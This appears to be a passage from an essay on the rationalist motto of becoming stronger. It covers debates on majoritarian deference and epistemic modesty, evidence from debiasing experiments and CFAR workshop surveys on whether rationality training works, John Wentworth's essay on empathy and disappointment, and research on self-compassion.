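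The wall is in a different place from the one in his second post. Finney pointed out that the average guess is usually much better than the average guesser. Only two of the 73 students beat the class's average. Another commenter added that if you really believe the average is more reliable than you are, moving towards it makes you better. Most of that class would have become stronger by deferring, at least at guessing the number of beans.

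Finney proposed solving the problem of lost information by having people publish what they would believe if they ignored the crowd. The four guessers, for example, would each write down a private guess and then bet on the average, 1,150. If they wrote down only their bets, the next person to join would learn nothing from the second, third and fourth numbers. Finney (2008) returned to the idea in *Naming beliefs*, crediting Rolf Nelson with noticing that we have no good name for these private beliefs. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on the EA Forum, similarly distinguishes credence "by my lights" from credence "all things considered".

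This solves the problem of information but creates one of motivation. Suppose a student in the class of 73 works hard on judging volumes and improves her private guess by 200 beans. The average moves by less than three. If she always bets on the average, she gets only the same tiny benefit from her work as everyone else. One commenter called majoritarianism "moral freeloading", since it may be good for one person but dangerous if everybody copies it. Majoritarianism takes away most of the reward for becoming stronger, though it doesn't forbid it, as Yudkowsky thought.

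### Who counts as above average?

It is also hard to decide whose opinions Finney's policy should average. In *Challenges of Majoritarianism*, Hanson asks whether to include babies, people who don't understand the question, or people not yet born, and what to do if the average differs from the view of the relevant experts. A commenter on Finney's post suggested asking everyone in the world what the Russian word *piva* means. It would be sensible to ask only Russian speakers, but then you are using your own judgement to pick out the people who know instead of trusting humanity as a whole.

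Later defenders of modesty accept this. *In defence of epistemic modesty* argues that your credence should nearly always follow the balance of opinion among your "epistemic peers and superiors", people at least as likely as you to be right, and that your own opinion should count for no more than any other peer's. In its example, your mother wants to make easy money by betting that Google's shares will fall, and you remind her that she is betting against hedge funds, which have every advantage over her. The philosopher Elga (2007) defends a similar principle in *Reflection and Disagreement*, arguing that you should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as your own. Otherwise, you could decide that you are the better judge just by noticing that you disagree and assuming that the other person made most of the mistakes.

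Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in his 2017 book, *Inadequate Equilibria*. Its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, asks when you should think you may be able to do something unusually well. His answer depends on the system you hope to beat. *New Book Summary*, a reader's summary, says that systems can end up "dumber" than the people in them, and that whether a given system has is a technical question. The stock market is hard to beat because anyone who spots a mistake can profit by correcting it. An outsider may have a chance where experts gain little by being right.

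The book also returns to the fear of standing out, now under the names "anxious underconfidence" and "status regulation". Someone shows anxious underconfidence if they liked physics but chose nursing because they were sure they could succeed as a nurse. In status regulation, people slap down anyone who tries to do much better than normal. He now bases the argument on readers recognising the feeling rather than on hunter-gatherers.

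Yudkowsky accepts that he could be wrong. LessWrong's *Modest Epistemology* distinguishes humility, which means expecting to be fallible and which he counts as a virtue, from modesty, which means deferring to other people's opinions. Advocates of modesty accept that some individuals beat the crowd, as two students did when guessing beans. In the 2007 comments, Yudkowsky named the central question: "Can you legitimately believe yourself to be above-average?" One of his critics later divided his position into two claims, that a careful outsider can do better than the experts in many cases, and that we can reliably recognise those cases. The two sides disagree mainly about the second claim. If the two best bean-guessers had no way of knowing they were the best, they should have deferred like everyone else.

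People can sometimes tell whether their judgment is better than the majority's. One commenter had scored 85 on a chemistry midterm when the class average was about 42. In the final exam, the same student was the only one to object that none of the answers to a question was correct, and was right. The student also expected to be worse than average at predicting sports results and would have deferred to the majority there. In *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, at the end of his book, Yudkowsky advises readers to test their skills wherever they can get an answer within a minute or a week. A forecaster could write down her own estimate and the crowd's, then count which is more often closer on the questions where she would have overruled the crowd.

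A good record on questions that are settled quickly may not carry over to those that take longer. Neither Finney nor Yudkowsky could point to a record on whether God exists. Finney said in his post that he had no religious faith, although most people in the world are religious. Yudkowsky replied that if Finney could overrule the majority about majoritarianism, he could overrule it about God as well.

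## Whether striving works and what it costs

People who took up the motto soon asked whether it worked. In *Make an Extraordinary Effort* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded that self-described rationalists "don't always seem to do all that much better in life". He thought this was because it takes a tremendous amount of rationality to stop making stupid mistakes. That is hard to disprove, since any rationalist who fails may have needed more rationality.

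Another explanation, from a commenter, was that intelligence seems to matter so much in rationality because there is no obvious way to train for being rational. Someone preparing for a marathon can get up at six every morning and run ten miles. In chess or tennis, an average person with thousands of hours of practice will beat a brilliant beginner, but the beginner would win if nobody could practise.

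### The community marks its own work

Yudkowsky took up this point, which he credited to Daniel Burfoot, in *A Sense That More Is Possible* (March 2009). He asked why rationalists aren't at the top of every elite that selects for thinking, and why most seem like ordinary people with "one more hobbyhorse to ride". One answer is that they have had less systematic training than a first-dan black belt. Martial artists can tell when they have hit someone, and their schools hold contests with clear winners. Researchers who try to reduce biases tend to train students for an hour and test them two weeks later. Yudkowsky wanted something more like a three-month summer programme in two versions, with half the students in each and a survey five years later. He thought people first had to have "the wish to become stronger", as the founders of the martial arts did.

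A commenter on *A Sense That More Is Possible* who knew karate schools wrote that few modern American ones let students hit anyone without a lot of padding, and that some students reach advanced belts without being able to fight. This weakens the comparison a little. A school can have training, belts and students who want to improve, and still teach very little if nobody checks the results.

Two days after Yudkowsky's essay, Vladimir Nesov asked LessWrong's members what they had become reliably better at. They mentioned thinking more clearly, having calmer family arguments and wasting less time on philosophical puzzles. One said he was steering better but not pedalling faster. Anna Salamon, who gave one of the more impressive lists of improvements, was surprised to see so few others like it, because she expected placebo effects and coincidence alone to produce some.

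In *Extreme Rationality* (2009), Scott Alexander took the thread as evidence that "x-rationality" had small practical benefits. He used the term for the techniques LessWrong teaches beyond what an intelligent, scientifically literate person already knows, so he was not questioning the value of ordinary good sense. People who have spent months studying something have a motive to believe it helped, so it is telling when even they report little benefit. The techniques had given Alexander himself clarity of mind but almost nothing he could point to in money, status or discoveries.

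Alexander guessed that the correlation between x-rationality and success was about 0.1. If he was right and both follow a bell curve, someone ahead of 84% of people in x-rationality would on average be ahead of only about 54% in success. But a handful of replies on a forum that had just opened is thin evidence for his guess.

His main explanation was akrasia, the failure to do what you have decided is best. He compared willpower to the ingredient that runs out first in a chemical reaction, after which adding more of the others makes no more product. He also thought most people already reason well enough about their own affairs. A pool player doesn't improve by studying calculus, even though calculus describes how the balls move.

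To test this, Alexander proposed counting your conscious decisions for a week or a month, noting which ones you made rationally, which ones x-rationality had at least a one-in-three chance of changing, and whether you then did what you had decided. After a few days, he found that he almost never used x-rationality and often ignored his own conclusions. For example, he decided to study instead of writing the post, but wrote it anyway.

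A commenter replied that people make predictably dumb decisions all the time, such as spending years training for a better-paid job without looking up what it pays or how many applicants get it. That mistake is expensive, but avoiding it takes no special technique. The example supports the motto better than it supports x-rationality, because these people lack the habit of asking how they could do better.

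A later commenter thought Yudkowsky's essay had not aged well, because several groups had tried to build the school he wanted and rationalists still weren't winning in the way he had imagined. The commenter counted the influence of Alexander's blog and of the effective altruism movement as successes, but not as products of the training Yudkowsky had described. The commenter proposed interviewing those involved to find out why the projects had fallen short, rather than urging people to try harder.

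### Can an hour's training reduce bias?

The short experiments that Yudkowsky thought unambitious have had better results than those the community has reported for itself. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, ran two such experiments with American intelligence-research funding. They paid people in Pittsburgh $30 to attend a training session and randomly assigned them to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. In the video, a narrator explained three biases and suggested ways to avoid them. In the first game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made judgements along the way. After each level they learned how biased they had been, and then practised.

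The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what you already think), the bias blind spot (thinking yourself less biased than your peers) and explaining people's actions by their character when their situation explains them better. The second covered being swayed by the first number you see, assuming that others feel as you do, and judging how likely something is by how typical it looks. Everyone took a test before training, another straight afterwards and a third online 8 or 12 weeks later. The table shows how far their average bias score fell from the first test.

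| Training | Straight afterwards | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

The researchers also tested how well people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. In the first experiment, the video raised viewers' scores from 35 to 69 out of 100, while the game raised players' scores only from 36 to 59. Yet the game reduced bias more than twice as much as the video. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint about people who confess to being biased and do nothing more about it, since you can get much better at naming a bias while still committing it nearly as often. Feedback and practice may explain the game's larger effect, but the game also took twice as long.

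Neither experiment had an untrained group. Random assignment shows that the game worked better than the video, at least at first, but not how much of the improvement either one caused. People may do better on a third test of this kind just because they have already taken two. They answered different questions each time, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. About a fifth of those who finished the session skipped the final test.

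The game players improved on three kinds of confirmation bias that the game had not covered, and two months later they did about as well on those as on the three it had covered. The training may have carried over, or the players may have become warier of trick questions. Older research gives reason for caution, since weather forecasters, as Morewedge and colleagues point out, are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge.

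Sellier and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field*, tested whether training against confirmation bias works outside the laboratory. They gave 290 graduate students a single training session. The students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. The timetable determined whether they did the case before or after the training, and nobody told them that it would measure their bias. Students who had already been trained were 29% less likely to choose the worse solution, the one that confirmed their initial hypothesis.

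This study did have an untrained comparison group, although students were assigned by timetable, which is not quite random. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* adds that the trained students chose the best solution more often, so the training had not simply made them distrust their first idea. It also cautions that this was a single field experiment that others need to repeat.

### A year after the workshop

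None of these people had to want to become stronger, and the Pittsburgh volunteers came for $30. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which grew out of the LessWrong community, taught people who did want to, in four-day workshops. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) surveyed participants about a week before their workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 people who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second.

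Keys measured changes in standard deviations. A change of 0.3 would take a participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd. Happiness rose by 0.19 and satisfaction with work by 0.36. Participants said they found a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 before. The largest gains were in planning and finishing projects (0.45) and in feeling that emotions helped more than they hindered (0.41). Income and hours worked did not change.

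The survey could not show whether people became less biased after the rationality workshop. Keys asked half the participants each question before the workshop and the other half afterwards, so that nobody would see the same question twice. On three of the four tests, including calibration, that left too few answers to detect a bias at all, let alone a change in it. The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Of those asked before the workshop, 34% got it right, compared with 43% of those asked afterwards, a difference small enough to be chance.

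The study also had no control group, which Keys says would have required finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year. He argues that participants were unlikely to have improved as much without attending. For instance, people in their twenties become more conscientious by about 0.03 a year, while the participants gained 0.24. Participants who waited longer before the second survey also didn't improve more.

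These are good arguments against slow, steady growth as the explanation, but people don't sign up for a workshop at a random moment. Someone who has just resolved to change their life might have had a better year even without CFAR's help. Participants also rated themselves, so the workshop may have just taught them which answers sounded good. Keys thinks this is most likely for planning around obstacles and for helpful emotions, which belong to the two measures that rose most.

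Admitting applicants by lottery can separate the effect of the workshop from the effect of wanting to improve, since presumably everyone who applies wants to. CFAR did this at some of its earliest workshops, admitting 15 people and using 17 others as controls. A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen, but CFAR said the group was too small to show anything less than a very large effect on something like income.

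Even a large trial of that kind would measure only the effect of the training. To measure the effect of wanting to improve, researchers would have to give the same training to people who differed in how much they wanted to improve, or find a way to strengthen that desire in half of them. Neither Morewedge and colleagues nor Keys did this. Keys did measure whether people believed they could change, and found no difference after a year, perhaps because they already scored 3.04 out of 4 when they arrived.

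### Disappointment with other people

Wanting to improve can also affect how you see people who don't seem to want to. In *My Empathy Is Rarely Kind*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) writes that when he imagines himself in other people's shoes, he usually feels disgust or disappointment. He disputes the common idea that this exercise makes you kinder to them.

Wentworth's first example is a comic video, *It's Not About the Nail*. A woman describes a relentless pressure in her head, and then the camera shows a nail in her forehead. When the man beside her suggests taking it out, she tells him to stop trying to fix things and just listen. Wentworth says that in her place it would not occur to him to leave the nail in, and that he would be disgusted with himself if he behaved as she does.

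The second example is a group project in machine learning at a college where the median student had a perfect score on the maths SAT. Wentworth liked his teammates but did most of the work, including the writing. This didn't bother him until a conversation with their professor made him think about why he had done so much of it. His teammates were clever enough, but only he had studied machine learning before. In their place, he would at least have watched a set of lectures before term began. He was hurt by "seeing what they could have been" and knowing that they had not tried for it.

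Wentworth uses the motto to explain his reaction. He treats his own shortcomings as things to fix or at least reduce, but he sees people who don't really want to become stronger. To get along with them, he stops imagining himself in their position and thinks of them "kind of like cute cats". He doesn't claim that everyone reacts this way, but he wants people who ask for more empathy to know that it won't always produce the kindness they expect.

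Several commenters replied that Wentworth was imagining himself in other people's situations without considering how they think. One wrote that if you are unusual, picturing how you would feel in someone's position won't tell you much unless you also consider that person's psychology. Another told him that he seemed to have a nail in his own head, and that he might have to accept that people can value different things.

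One of Wentworth's defenders said that the video portrays the woman simply as an idiot, and that it is pleasant but false to believe that everyone is doing their best. A critic answered that her nail is visible, obviously harmful and probably removable, while people who ask to be listened to are usually more reasonable than she is. But another commenter thought most people do have a problem like the nail, such as never exercising or putting off a repair. Wentworth's defenders also pointed to the teammates, who were real. They said that if empathy should rarely make you judge people more harshly, his critics should find better examples instead of implying that he had misjudged the ones he gave.

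The critics are right to object to Wentworth's method of imagining himself in his teammates' place. He would have had to stop caring about his goals to behave as they did, so their behaviour looks contemptible to him. But a teammate who spent those four years on friends or music may have cared as much about those goals as Wentworth did about machine learning. The defenders are right that the teammates owed something to a project they had joined, but that would be a complaint about fairness, and Wentworth says he was happy to do the work.

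Wentworth's reaction doesn't follow from the motto, because *tsuyoku naritai* expresses the speaker's own wish and sets no standard for anyone else. But people who repeat it daily may find it hard not to apply it to others, and Wentworth is unusually frank about what happens when they do.

### Does it have to hurt?

Wentworth anticipates the suggestion that his disgust is a flaw to fix. He would welcome a better way of relating to people, but only if it made him stronger, and he does not intend to lower his standards for himself unless that would help him achieve more. His position therefore depends partly on whether people improve more when they are hard on themselves, which is a factual question.

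A commenter on *Make an Extraordinary Effort* objected to measuring progress by strain, arguing that it doesn't matter how much backbreaking effort you make, only whether you "get the cause and effect right". Someone later linked to *Pain is not the unit of effort*, a 2020 LessWrong post by alkjash, who argues that people wrongly treat suffering as proof that they are trying hard. If your wrists ache when you lift weights, you are probably using bad form or too much weight. Similarly, the overconfident forecaster improved her score without strain by writing 70% instead of 90%, whereas feeling terrible about her record would have changed nothing.

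Some tasks hurt, and a marathon runner who stops at the first discomfort won't finish. The objection is only to using pain as the measure of effort.

The psychologists Juliana Breines and Serena Chen tested a gentler approach in four experiments published in 2012. In one, students did badly on a hard vocabulary test. The researchers told some of them that many people find such tests difficult and that they shouldn't be too hard on themselves. They told others that they must be intelligent to have got into Berkeley, and gave the rest neither message. The students could then study for as long as they liked before a second test, and the first group studied longest. In the other experiments, people encouraged to be kind to themselves about a weakness or a wrong they had done were more inclined to believe they could change, or said they were more motivated to.

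This counts against the fear that self-compassion leads to complacency. But only the vocabulary experiment measured how hard people worked to improve, and it recorded minutes of study in a single session rather than years of effort. Breines and Chen compared self-compassion with praise, distraction or no intervention, and never asked a group to criticise themselves. The experiments therefore don't show whether a student as hard on himself as Wentworth would have studied longer or given up.
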